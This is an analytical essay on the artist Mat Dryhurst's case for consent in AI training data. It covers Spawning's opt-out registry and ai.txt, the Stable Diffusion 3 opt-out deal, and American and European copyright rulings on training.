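# Mat Dryhurst on consent and fair use in AI training

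## Why does Dryhurst want consent for training data without stopping AI?

Mat Dryhurst is a British artist and technologist, born in 1984, who lives in Berlin and makes most of his work with his wife, the American musician Holly Herndon. He argues that AI development should continue, but that developers should have the consent of the people whose work they train on. Both views grew out of things he built. In October 2015 he released Saga, a publishing tool that let artists keep control of a video or image after other websites had embedded it. FACT's *Saga is an embeddable platform* (2015) reported that an artist could cover the work with a slogan on a page they disliked, or charge a site that ran advertising beside it. For Herndon's album *Proto* (2019), the couple trained an AI model, Spawn, on singers who had agreed to take part. Herndon later told the interviewer Luz Maria Orozco that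 the album rested on "consenting data", which came from a vocal ensemble she had started and from audiences who sang at training ceremonies. Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists* reported that the couple launched Spawning in September 2022 with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, the founders of a software studio. Spawning builds tools that let artists record whether developers may train on their work.

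A generative model is a program that learns from existing examples, called training data, to produce new text, pictures or sound. Developers of image models usually start by scraping, which means using software to collect pictures and their captions from public web pages. LAION-5B, the collection behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, covers 5.8 billion images. In one common design, the training software adds random noise to a picture, the model predicts the noise, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction more accurate. Over many millions of repetitions, the numbers come to encode which shapes go with the word "horse" and which brushwork goes with a certain painter's name. The finished model holds no library of the pictures, although it can memorise some of them, and a user who types the painter's name gets new pictures in that painter's manner.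 The model relies heavily on labels to make these links. Dryhurst explained to Jebb in *All together now* (2024) that he and Herndon tagged choral recordings with the names of the choirs so that they could "invoke" each one later.

Four terms recur in the dispute over such training. Under an opt-in rule, a developer may train on a work only if its owner agrees first. Under an opt-out rule, the developer may train on it unless the owner objects. Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The European Union's text and data mining exception lets anyone run automated analysis on works they can lawfully access. For commercial purposes, they may do so only if the owner has not reserved the right. That reservation must be machine-readable, according to The AI Downside's *Is It Legal for AI to Train on Your Data?* (2026).

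### The essay of 2023

Dryhurst set out his case in January 2023, in ArtReview's *AI Art and the Problem of Consent*. He and Herndon use "spawning" to mean making unlimited new works from training data, because they thought the comparison with sampling was misleading. A musician who samples puts part of an existing recording into a new one, and a collagist cuts up particular pictures, but spawning need not reproduce any particular passage. Herndon told Orozco that the model learns the features of a voice and can then produce endless songs in that voice. Dryhurst argues that this automation makes spawning different in kind from a person assembling one new piece from fragments. Because the machine can turn out any number of works in someone's style or likeness, he concludes that it calls for new frameworks of consent and attribution.

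The distinction between sampling and spawning does not obviously favour Dryhurst. A sampler takes an identifiable piece of someone's work, while the user of a model may take none, so spawning borrows less by the older measure of how much was copied. Dryhurst needs another measure, and the phrase "style or likeness" suggests one, since a good voice model can affect every song the singer might still make, whereas a sample involves only one recording.

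He then goes back to the 1960s to explain how so much material became available to collect. Ted Nelson, who conceived of hypertext, planned a worldwide library called Xanadu in which every link ran both ways. Readers could have traced any passage back to its source, and the same links could have carried payments. Tim Berners-Lee drew on Nelson's work when he invented the World Wide Web, but his links run one way, so a page holds no record of what links to it. Anyone could now republish a picture with nothing to connect it to its maker. Dryhurst had drawn this contrast years before image generators existed, when he discussed Saga with Sutherland in *Data Sagacity and Site-Specificity*. In the 2023 essay he extends it to social media, where people post without pay and the rewards go to whoever attracts the most attention. His history ends with AI companies that have the computing power to analyse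 trillions of data points, and he calls their arrival "the revenge of free media". He marvels at what they have made but regrets that they made it from data nobody had knowingly offered for the purpose.

This history explains why the names are missing better than it explains what to do about it. No link could record what a model absorbs. Even on Xanadu, a generated picture would have had no single source to link back to, because the model's numbers were adjusted using billions of examples. Traceable origins would have helped earlier, by letting developers find the makers and ask them. Dryhurst objects to the lack of traceable origins, but it also makes his remedy harder to carry out. Joe Mullin described this problem on Techdirt in June 2026, in an attack on a Californian bill that would make developers list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. He wrote that the US Copyright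 Office has no machine-readable list of such works, and that ownership information on the open web is often missing or impossible to verify. The bill would require only disclosure, but a duty to ask first would face the same problem.

Dryhurst stands between two camps. Free culture, the movement around the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the Creative Commons licences, held that copyright law choked creativity and that people should share more freely. Strict defenders of intellectual property want permission and payment for each use. Dryhurst calls both insufficient but says little in the essay about why. Its history suggests an objection to free culture, since sharing without attribution left creators with no say once companies found a new use for their work. The essay does not give an objection to strict copyright, but in 2022 he told Input that Spawning did not want to build tools for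 takedown notices and "copyright hell", and that he doubted they would work. ArtsJournal's *Old Laws New Ghosts* (2026) develops the complaint further, arguing that the copyright frame has hampered creative work while mostly benefiting corporations.

### Why he wants development to continue

Dryhurst is enthusiastic about AI, and this shapes what he wants consent for. In the essay he says he believes deeply in "AI-augmented expression" and does not want to limit experiments. He told Freethink's *How AI is changing music forever* that he saw no conflict between excitement about machine learning and concern for artists' welfare, and that assuming a conflict would close off possibilities "still on the table". He expects artists to gain mostly new kinds of work. They can build models and set the rules for how others use them, as he and Herndon did with her voice. More recently he has pointed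 to coding agents, AI systems that write programs on request. He expects them to give everyone a means of expression that used to require a rare skill.

He also doubts that AI will replace artists. He writes that a practice is more than a style, and that what people value in art is largely social, because they care who is speaking and what it means to honour that person. Software could imitate the sound of a choir, but he and Herndon started a real one when they began to train neural networks, because a synthetic choir would have missed the point of singing together. In *Three of the world's leading artists discuss generative art and AI*, he told Estorick that where anyone can generate an image, its value comes from context and constraint, such as the size of an edition or the ideas behind a model.

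This is persuasive about art but much less so about artists' incomes. An illustrator who draws packaging sells pictures, and the buyer may not care who made them. Dryhurst half concedes this. He told Chiou in *In Conversation With* (2025) that talk of replacement was often "silly", but that he did not know whether the traditional culture industry's idea of a "creative person" would exist in fifteen years. He pointed out that very few musicians make a living from recordings even now. So he is confident that people will go on making and valuing art, but many of them could still lose their trade.

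### Does scale create a duty to ask?

The essay's most important step is to argue that because machines can generate without limit, the people who train them have a duty. The strongest argument against it is that a model learns from works much as people do. Painters study in museums and novelists read other novelists, and nobody thinks they must first ask permission. In *Is it free software?*, rgmoore (2026), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, proposed settling copyright disputes about AI by asking whether the same act would be infringement if a human did it. The moral version of this argument is that if it is innocent to learn from a published work once, doing it faster or more often does not make it wrong, and if somebody then generates a near copy, the fault lies in the copy.

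An objection to AI training based on scale alone would also apply to other kinds of automated reading. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble defended automated reading of public web pages as a central value of the open internet, and listed journalism, security research and the Internet Archive's preservation of old websites among its uses. These programs read far more than any person could, yet few people think the Archive wrongs every website whose owner it didn't ask.

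Herndon and Dryhurst have given their opponents some arguments to use against them. Stereogum's *Inhuman After All*, a profile from the time of *Proto*, describes Spawn as an "AI baby" that learns as human babies do. Herndon told Hans Ulrich Obrist, the artistic director of London's Serpentine gallery, that people learn to speak by mimicking those around them, and she has argued in Scientific American that creativity was always collective and AI only makes this visible. If everyone borrows from everyone, it is harder to see why AI in particular needs permission.

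Dryhurst could still reply that people tolerate others learning freely from their work under conditions they seldom have to spell out. A student learns slowly, can make only a limited number of pictures in a lifetime, and usually joins the community she learned from, where others learn from her in turn. A company that sells access to a model meets none of these conditions, so the tolerance people extend to human learners does not automatically apply to it. Similarly, anyone may glance at a stranger in the street, but most people would want a say over a network of cameras that identifies every passer-by, every day, even though each single act of looking is harmless.

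The reply cannot rest on scale alone. A web archive preserves the source and leads readers to it, while a model can produce something that replaces it. Dryhurst's own examples also suggest that replacement matters. He told Input that pictures in the style of Rembrandt did not trouble him, since Rembrandt is dead and thoroughly canonised, but that he worried about living, mid-career artists with a distinctive style. That is a good reason to seek consent from an illustrator whose name users type into a generator, but a weak reason to seek it from someone who took one holiday photograph among 5.8 billion images. Yet he told Bauman in *Mat Dryhurst on Becoming Infinite* (October 2024) that the most likely good outcome was a "universal consent protocol", a common system through which people could reserve rights over their data. To justify a system that covers everyone, he needs a reason that does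 not depend on imitation.

### Respect, payment and collaboration

Dryhurst has given several reasons over the years and tends to run them together. The legal scholar Guido Westkamp sees a similar confusion in the law. In an abstract that appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models* (2026), he argues that disputes about how long a copy lasts during training reveal little about the interests at stake, which he identifies as economic substitution and personality. Dryhurst's reasons fall roughly into the same two categories, and he adds a third, collaboration.

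Respect for the maker is the oldest of his reasons. He told Martin in *Mat Dryhurst* (2015) that he did not mind how many people shared his work but did mind where and how they shared it, and that he feared misrepresentation. At Spawning's launch he spoke of establishing "a common respect". Herndon described the idea to Herman in *Rethinking creativity in the digital era* as a rule of manners, that you should treat others as you would like to be trained on. She also reported that the singers in one of their projects had little interest in the details of how others might use their recordings, but liked being asked. Respect is owed even to the holiday photographer, who has nothing to sell, and paying someone afterwards does not make up for failing to ask. This reason does not settle how much asking is enough. A clear and easy way to refuse might be sufficient when the stake is one photograph's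 slight influence on a model.

Dryhurst also spoke about economic fairness in the same conversation with Martin, accusing internet companies of building "empires off the back of free labor"; the 2023 essay describes new empires in a similar tone. But this kind of fairness requires paying artists, which can be done without their consent. A government could tax AI companies and give artists the proceeds without asking them. Dryhurst has also grown warier of payment. He told Chiou that the social network X filled with attention-grabbing material once it began to pay its users, and that he missed the days when nobody there earned anything.

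The essay closes with another reason, collaboration. Dryhurst writes that without consent, relationships that people might have nurtured never form. He told Input he believed that more artists would eventually opt in than out. Collaboration is the reason most closely tied to his enthusiasm for AI, because here consent improves the model. Willing singers turn up, follow a songbook and record with care. But it is a weak argument for a duty to ask, because a company that wants five billion captioned pictures and no relationship with anyone who made them loses little by not asking. That leaves respect as the support for a general duty, and it is the reason Dryhurst has developed least.

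### What he has said since

In his recent statements, Dryhurst keeps the principle but changes its emphasis. In a February 2025 interview with Lula (2025), *EX.751 Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst*, the couple summed up their position as "pro-AI" and "pro-consent", though it is unclear from the published notes which of them was speaking. That July, Dryhurst told Chiou that everybody should ultimately have the right to choose what they participate in.

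In 2023 Dryhurst criticized both free culture and strict copyright, but he now mostly criticizes copyright. In late 2025 he told Mackay in *Artificial Means Human-made* that progressives who would have found it controversial to defend copyright ten years earlier now felt obliged to side with Getty Images, the picture agency. He called this absurd. In 2026 he told Meier in *Who Shapes Culture?* that many of the people most afraid of authoritarian AI were committed to copyright regimes under which only a handful of companies could train or deploy models. He wants open models instead, which anyone can download and run. On The Culture Journalist's *Opinionated software*, a podcast on which he was a guest, the hosts trace part of this view to his years at Spawning, which they say taught him about the limits of current copyright debates.

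A second change is harder to reconcile with the essay. Dryhurst told Mackay that he and Herndon wanted to resist a renewed individualism in which each person insists that their own picture is special; "none of us are special", he said, except in aggregate. If he is right, taking one person's picture without asking seems less of an insult than it did in 2023. His answer, as far as he has given one, is that joining something larger is admirable when people choose it. He told Bauman that giving one's work to the public domain, where no copyright restricts it, is "beautiful and noble", but that it should ideally be a matter of consent. He told Chiou that he and Herndon let anyone use their own data as they like by default. He also supports tools that let other people refuse.

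## Why did he begin with opt-out, and has it worked?

Spawning built its first tools around opt-out, a surprising choice for a founder who believes in consent, because opt-out treats silence as permission. Dryhurst defended it on practical grounds. He told VentureBeat in December 2022 that most people would deal with "a few models from large organizations", and that he saw no reason for those organisations to reject a list of refusals from Spawning. He admitted that Spawning could not enforce opt-outs completely, because anyone can technically scrape the web. But a first agreement with a big developer would set a precedent, and an artist could register once and let Spawning pass the refusal on to every company.

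The plan depended on the developers' goodwill. Dryhurst argued that Spawning was doing them a favour by taking over a chore, "so they can focus on the science". He told MIT Technology Review (*Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion*, 2022) that he hoped the service would add to legislation, or make up for its absence, until clear rules arrived.

He also saw refusal as a first stage. He predicted that more artists would eventually opt in than out, provided that artists and developers first established some respect for each other. Artists have more reason to consider opting in if they know that a company will honor a refusal. Starting with opt-out also made sense as bargaining. An opt-in rule would have forced Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to discard almost everything it trained on, whereas a list of refusals would remove a small share. Stability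 AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, shared Dryhurst's prediction. He wrote that most people would opt in over time "for richer experiences", and that the company believed it had no legal reason to offer an opt-out at all.

### How a refusal reaches a developer

LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION compiled, is essentially a table with billions of rows. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that each row holds an image's web address, a caption and a few scores, such as the probability that the image carries a watermark. The table contains no images, so a developer who wants to train on it runs software that downloads each image from the server that stores it, sometimes years after LAION compiled the table.

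Spawning's search site, Have I Been Trained?, shows people the pictures behind the addresses so they can find and mark their own work. The Do Not Train Registry stores each refusal under the media file's address. Spawning also gives developers a free program, Data Diligence, to check addresses against the registry at the moment of download and skip the refused ones.

Website owners could already use a robots.txt file, a convention from the 1990s, to list the parts of a site that crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers are programs that follow links and copy pages. Spawning thought this check, made when a page is crawled, came too early. Dataset builders extract image addresses from pages that a crawler has already copied, and the software that later downloads the images goes straight to the image server without opening robots.txt. So if a photographer finds her pictures in LAION-5B and then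 adds a robots.txt file, it won't stop them from being downloaded, because the dataset already lists their addresses. A crawler can also find the address of her picture on another site that embeds it, where that site's robots.txt applies instead of hers.

In May 2023 Spawning proposed its own file for website owners to set rules for AI training. According to Spawning's *ai.txt*, downloading software reads the file from the site that hosts an image just before fetching the image, regardless of where it got the image's address. Owners can change their rules and have the change apply to the next download. They can also set different rules for different media and refuse AI training without disappearing from ordinary search engines.

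Suppose an illustrator's poster appears on her portfolio site, a festival's website and a fan's blog. Her ai.txt file covers only the portfolio, so she has to find the other two copies and register a refusal for each. Spawning said it automatically opted out exact duplicates, which might cover the festival's copy, but the fan may have cropped or resized the picture. If she finishes all three refusals in June, a developer who checks the registry in July won't download any of the copies, but a model that finished training in May keeps whatever it learned from them. Barbara Rasin, a law student writing on a Berkeley law journal's blog in 2025, pointed out that a real withdrawal would require the company to retrain its model every time somebody opted out.

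### The agreement with Stability AI

Stability AI agreed in December 2022 to train Stable Diffusion 3 without any work whose owner had opted out through Spawning. Dryhurst first said artists had "around a couple of weeks" to opt out, but the deadline was 3 March 2023. Spawning then announced that artists had withdrawn 80 million works and called this a significant precedent, The Decoder reported in *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

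Individual artists accounted for very few of the opt-outs. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that just over 40,000 works, or about one in 2,000, were refused through Have I Been Trained? The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation, where artists show portfolios, and large rights holders such as the picture agency Shutterstock. In some cases the platform excluded its artists' images by default, according to The Decoder. Those artists had something close to opt-in without asking for it, so the total shows little about how many artists wanted to refuse.

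Eighty million images is about 3.5 per cent of the more than 2.3 billion used to train Stable Diffusion. The true share was probably lower, because the refusals applied to the whole of LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion used less than half of it. Some of the refusals must have been for images that the model would never have been trained on.

Stability AI promised to apply the refusals, but its own documents do not clearly confirm that it did. Brooks (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee as the company's head of public policy, said that it would honour over 160 million opt-out requests in "upcoming training". A month later, Brooks (2023), in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, wrote that the company filtered its data for opt-outs and would incorporate them in future training. Stability AI previewed the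 model in February 2024. The company's research paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), lists sexual images, images with low aesthetic scores and duplicates as the material filtered out before training, but does not list refused works. On the model card, the public description of the released model, Stability AI wrote that it used synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", but did not mention opt-outs when describing the training data.

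The confirmation came from Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, which stated that the images in the company's registry had been removed from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and a sister model, Stable Cascade. Stability AI probably did apply the refusals, since Spawning worked with it on the arrangement. The researchers' list deals with safety and quality, so its omission of the refusals is weak evidence against this. But artists have to take this on trust, because neither the paper nor the model card lists the training images.

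Tom's Guide's *StabilityAI reveals Stable Diffusion 3* also reported that Stability AI had used the registry and had filtered over 1.5 billion images from the dataset before training. The article does not separate opt-outs from images removed for other reasons. If all of them were opt-outs, the registry had grown almost twentyfold in a year, and platforms and large rights holders must have supplied nearly all of that growth.

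### What refusing costs

In AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated how much time opting out would take artists. They assumed that artists wanted to opt out 100 million images and needed a minute per image to upload it, go through the search results and select the matches. That comes to about 1.67 million hours. At $15 an hour, the cost is $25 million, or 25 cents an image. The total was about a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised.

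Nobody has done that much work. At the same rate, the 40,000 refusals made through the search site would have taken about 670 hours, worth $10,000. But the estimate was a fair guide to what a mass refusal by individuals would have cost in March 2023, because Spawning's tools for removing many images at once were not ready by the deadline.

Spawning later let people select many search results together, or register a whole domain in one step, which also covers anything the owner adds afterwards. Suppose the 100 million images are on 200,000 portfolio sites with 500 images each, and an owner needs ten minutes to register a site and prove ownership by email. The total falls to about 33,000 hours, or $500,000, a fiftieth of the original estimate. If one image in ten also has a copy on somebody else's site, and refusing each copy still takes a minute once it has been found, those 10 million copies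 add $2.5 million, five times the cost of registering all the portfolios.

Even if opting out takes less work, artists still have to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly that AI companies push the burdens of their business onto other people, and they blame the companies for this rather than the artists who made the tool. Dryhurst's argument for a single opt-out list partly answers the objection, because artists would have more work if every developer ran its own scheme. Spawning warned that Google and Meta had already begun running their own.

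### Low take-up, stray copies and silence

Ed Newton-Rex (2024) argued against the whole opt-out approach in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. He is a composer who led development of Stability AI's music generator before leaving the company. One of his objections is that most people never learn they can opt out. In a blog post of the same title, he cites a July 2024 Cloudflare study in which only 16 per cent of the 100 most visited sites that Cloudflare hosted blocked AI crawlers. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10 per cent did. Yet in polls, 93 per cent of musicians in Australia and New Zealand, and 94 per cent of visual artists in Britain, said AI companies should pay rights holders for training.

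These figures do not all measure the same thing. A musician who wants payment might accept a training deal, so some of the 90 per cent at AudioSparx may have been content. Newton-Rex has better evidence that people do not know about opt-outs from the online course platform Udemy, where users were angry to discover that they had missed the opt-out period. Spawning responded by working through platforms, which can refuse on behalf of people who have never heard of the registry. Nearly all of the 80 million came through platforms, but this approach leaves out anyone whose work is not on a cooperating platform.

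The polls also suggest that many artists would opt in at the right price, which is not quite what Dryhurst predicted. An opt-out registry can't be used to test his prediction because it has no data on people who haven't opted out. By March 2023 Spawning had opened an opt-in service for artists whose identity it had verified, but the announcement did not include the number of artists who had used it.

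Newton-Rex's objection about copies applies to more than the illustrator's three addresses. A composer's music turns up in other people's videos, and readers post screenshots of a journalist's article. Labels inside the file do not solve this, because sites such as X remove them when users upload pictures. He also doubts that software could recognise every altered copy, or a song within a film. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* compares the available methods to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but cover most of the sandwich when stacked. The company advises people to register their own domains first, then search LAION-5B for copies, and then use a browser extension to opt out any others they come across. This is sensible advice for a patient professional with a few hundred pictures, but it does little about copies the artist never sees. Spawning concedes that people using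 the extension "have to know where to find" their work.

He also discusses synthetic data, which one model generates and another trains on. He writes that no opt-out scheme has required developers to remove synthetic data made by models trained on opted-out works. A registry of addresses cannot be used to identify such data, and Stability AI lists synthetic data among the sources for Stable Diffusion 3.

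Even if a registry caught every copy, critics could still object that failing to opt out is not the same as consenting. Karla Ortiz, an artist and board member of the Concept Art Association, told MIT Technology Review that under opt-out "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". She wanted Stability AI to destroy its database and every model trained on it. A later study for the European Parliament raised a milder objection. Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright calls for overhaul* reports that the study concluded opt-in would protect authors more fairly, since rights holders often lack the technical means or the awareness to opt out.

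Dryhurst replies that opt-out was a stopgap. In 2022 artists had no practical way to keep their work out of the next version of Stable Diffusion, and a few months later they had one. Spawning has since described Source.Plus, its collection of training data free of copyright restrictions, as a step "toward fully consenting model training", which implies that the opt-out registry fell short of that. The stopgap argument is a convincing defence of building the registry, but it does not show that developers have permission to use every work not listed there. Newton-Rex accepts opt-out where people get a clear chance to refuse, as with the unsubscribe link in a marketing email. Nobody sends such a notice to the owner of a holiday photograph in LAION-5B, so the owner is not shown even the modest respect that an easy way to refuse might provide.

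The precedent Dryhurst wanted could also make opt-in harder to win, if governments treat a voluntary stopgap as a fair settlement. The British government came close to this in December 2024, when it proposed to let developers train on any work unless its owner had reserved that right. One mechanism it considered was a "do not train" registry. As Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* recounts, respondents argued that individuals could not opt out across so many platforms and copies, and the government shelved the plan.

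### The registry in 2026

The registry is now in poor condition. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects, describes the public site as under maintenance and the system as apparently in a "transitional state". The last update it lists is a Have I Been Trained? feature from September 2025. The latest available figure for the registry's size is still 1.5 billion images, from early 2024.

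Spawning named Stability AI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, as its partners. Stability AI agreed to exclude opted-out works from a model. According to Creative Commons, Hugging Face showed developers reports on eligible datasets, listing the opted-out items and how to remove them. Spawning was counting on other big developers to follow Stability AI, but there is no public sign that OpenAI, Google or Midjourney has adopted the registry.

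Website owners meanwhile have too many ways to refuse. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, counts at least ten mechanisms, which publishers have adopted unevenly and which sometimes conflict. IPTC recommended thirteen techniques in March 2026. The EU's intellectual property office compared Spawning's tools with several rivals and considered none ideal, mainly because none came with enforcement, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The office found that robots.txt, the file Spawning had hoped to improve on, was the nearest thing to a standard, but thought it too crude to last.

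Engineers who work on internet standards have taken up the same problem. In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical development of the internet, held a workshop on how websites could express preferences about AI, which Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) summarised in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*. One workshop paper, *Expressing preferences for data use*, observed that ai.txt sorts uses by type of medium, and compared this with broader classes such as commercial, research or private use. A photographer who would welcome researchers but not a commercial image generator needs the broader classes. Spawning has accepted that ai.txt is unfinished, writing in *Reflections on the Hamburg Court’s Ruling on LAION* that the file should become a community-governed standard and that the company was helping Open Future, a European think tank, to define a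 shared vocabulary.

A study for the European Commission supports a single EU registry of refusals, which is the proposal closest to Dryhurst's original plan. The registry would identify works by digital fingerprints, short codes computed from the content, instead of by web address. According to Pinsent Masons, such a code stays the same when somebody renames a file, converts it to another format or makes a nearly identical copy. One refusal could then cover the illustrator's portfolio and the festival's website, and perhaps the fan's blog, depending on how much the fan had changed the picture. So far the Commission has asked only whether such a registry is feasible.

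## Where does he stand on fair use and the copyright lawsuits?

Dryhurst has said a lot about copyright but very little about the court cases. In his ArtReview essay he wrote that he had no desire to "enshrine outdated IP laws", but a year later he told Obrist that he and Herndon were "not free-information ideologues". He wanted intellectual property standards that "understand and digest the role of the transformer", the type of neural network behind most language models, but he did not go on to describe them.

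Dryhurst has no known public position on fair use. He does not appear to have said whether training on copyrighted work without permission is lawful in the United States, or which side he favours in any particular suit. In May 2023, he and Herndon devoted an episode of their podcast, *Interdependence*, to AI training law, with the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz. The episode notes mention the law's "particularities and uncertainties" but state no position. His closest comment is a complaint to Mackay about progressives who feel obliged to support Getty Images, which has sued Stability AI. That remark was about political loyalties and is weak evidence of what he thinks of Getty's legal claims.

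### Permissive IP

Dryhurst told Obrist that he and Herndon took a "permissive IP" approach with Holly+, the AI model of Herndon's voice. He credits the phrase to their friend Jay Springett. Anyone may sing through the model, on the condition that Herndon gets half the profits from the results. Under permissive IP, as Holly+ applies it, the owner allows use by default and asks for a share of what the user earns, rather than forbidding use by default and negotiating exceptions, as copyright owners usually do.

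Copyright gives Herndon few rights over her voice that she could waive because, as Dryhurst pointed out in the same conversation, nobody can copyright a voice. Copyright protects a particular recording and the song on it. A developer who trains on Herndon's albums copies those recordings, but someone who then generates a new song in her voice, without copying any passage, uses nothing that copyright covers. Other laws apply when a seller trades on a singer's identity. Dryhurst gave the example of a CD falsely labelled as Taylor Swift's, which would get its seller into trouble over publicity rights, which cover the commercial use of a person's name and likeness. In the US these rights differ from state to state. Tennessee, where Herndon grew up, extended its law to voices in 2024.

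The same goes for a painter's style, which anyone may imitate. Copyright is therefore weakest at protecting "style or likeness", which a model can reproduce without limit and which is the main concern of the 2023 essay. This is a better objection to strict copyright than Dryhurst's usual one about red tape and big companies. An illustrator who wins a copyright suit over training wins because a company copied her files, but her complaint may be about the imitations. Similarly, *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, takes the problems of consent, attribution and fair compensation seriously but argues that copyright might be the wrong tool for them.

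### What American courts have decided

American judges weigh four factors when a defendant claims fair use. One is the purpose of the use, especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose instead of replacing it. The others are how creative the original is, how much of it the defendant took, and how the use affects the original's market. AI developers usually copy whole works, many of them highly creative, so most of the argument is about purpose and market harm.

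Consent is not one of the four fair use factors. The makers of a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" had asked the publisher for permission and been refused, and the Supreme Court said in 1994 that the refusal did not count against them. Similarly, an artist's entry in the Do Not Train Registry would probably not change the decision of an American judge who had already found the training fair.

The main case about image generators began in January 2023, a month after Stability AI agreed to honour Spawning's opt-outs. The artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. Ortiz had already objected that opt-out leaves everyone "automatically opted in". On their website, Stable Diffusion Litigation, the artists' lawyers complain of training with "no consent, no credit, and no compensation". Dryhurst might have said the same, but the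 lawyers also call Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". In his essay, published the month the suit was filed, he insisted that generating work from a model is fundamentally different from collage.

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims in October 2023 but let them amend those claims, according to Dunning and Harris (2023) in *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit*, written for clients of the law firm that represents Midjourney. He let Andersen proceed with her claim that Stability AI had copied her registered works for training. To show that her pictures were in the dataset, she relied on search results from Have I Been Trained?, a site Spawning had built so that artists could refuse the use of their work in AI training. Orrick accepted the results as reasonable grounds for her belief.

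The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that at a later hearing, in May 2024, DeviantArt's lawyer called the company's conduct "classic fair use" and stressed that nobody had accused its users of getting an infringing picture out of the model. Laura Matson, for the artists, replied that their images were still "reproducible" and that it was too early to discuss fair use. That August, Orrick let the central copyright claims proceed without deciding the fair-use question, and the two sides began gathering evidence. In April 2026, *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) still described fair use as the central issue in dozens of American suits.

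Book authors got a ruling sooner. Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, and compared AI training to the way people learn, a comparison highlighted on the law firm Stracher Law's site. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to keep millions of pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that had bought all the books would have owed nothing for training on them, even if every author objected.

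Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey. Both judges sat in the Northern District of California and ruled without a trial, but they took "dramatically different views" of fair use, according to Mass Law Blog. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, but these authors lost because they had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He suggested that they should have argued "market dilution", the idea that a model can flood the market with competing books even if none of them copies a sentence from the originals. He rejected Alsup's comparison with human learning because teaching a child to write does not give other people a tool for producing countless competing books.

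Dryhurst's argument from scale is very similar, and Chhabria's reasoning suggests how a court could use it. But market dilution protects people who sell their work, such as a romance novelist who might prove that generated romances have cut into her sales. It wouldn't help someone with one holiday photograph in LAION-5B, who has no sales to lose. The theory also has yet to win a case for authors, and Mass Law Blog warns that it could significantly harm AI innovation if other courts adopt it. Rozenshtein and Samuelson (2025) discussed the two rulings on a podcast that September and treated dilution as one of the core questions that courts were handling differently.

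The most senior court to rule against an AI developer is the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in a case about an older kind of AI. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a research service whose editors write short summaries of the points in each court decision. In September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. ROSS was building a direct rival to Westlaw, and its tool pointed lawyers to existing decisions without writing anything new. The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, which leaves open whether training generative AI is fair use. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states and the US Virgin Islands, not in California, where Andersen's case is.

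### Why Spawning built on European law

A copyright owner's refusal to allow AI training can decide a case in Europe, though it carries little weight in an American court. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, but the exception stops covering a work once the owner has reserved their rights in a valid machine-readable form. A company that copies the work for commercial training then needs a licence or some other exception. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of.

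Spawning designed ai.txt with Article 4 in mind. It wrote in its announcement that many people saw robots.txt as optional, whereas ai.txt gave owners an explicit, machine-readable way to refuse. The company also hoped the practice would spread beyond Europe, as cookie consent forms had.

A German case supports the emphasis on format. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025, partly because the prohibition did not count as machine-readable by the technology of 2021. A file such as ai.txt would have avoided that problem, but Kneschke would still have lost because the court also accepted LAION's defence under the research exception. Publishers still write their reservations as ordinary sentences.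 The blogger giovanh quotes one from Penguin Random House that cites Article 4(3), the paragraph on reservations.

The EU's AI Act gives developers another reason to look for such notices. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have needed a policy for identifying and respecting rights reservations under Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever they train their models.

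### Access and leverage

The best argument for fair use, from Dryhurst's point of view, is that it keeps the field open to newcomers. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that even if developers could strike a deal with every owner, most would-be competitors could not afford the licences at current prices. It adds that no one will build models without the biases of the existing ones unless new developers can enter the field. In *EFF to Courts*, a statement from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue that wider copyright would protect existing gatekeepers and the profits of large rights holders without helping individual artists. Dryhurst made much the same complaint to Meier about copyright regimes that only a handful of companies could survive.

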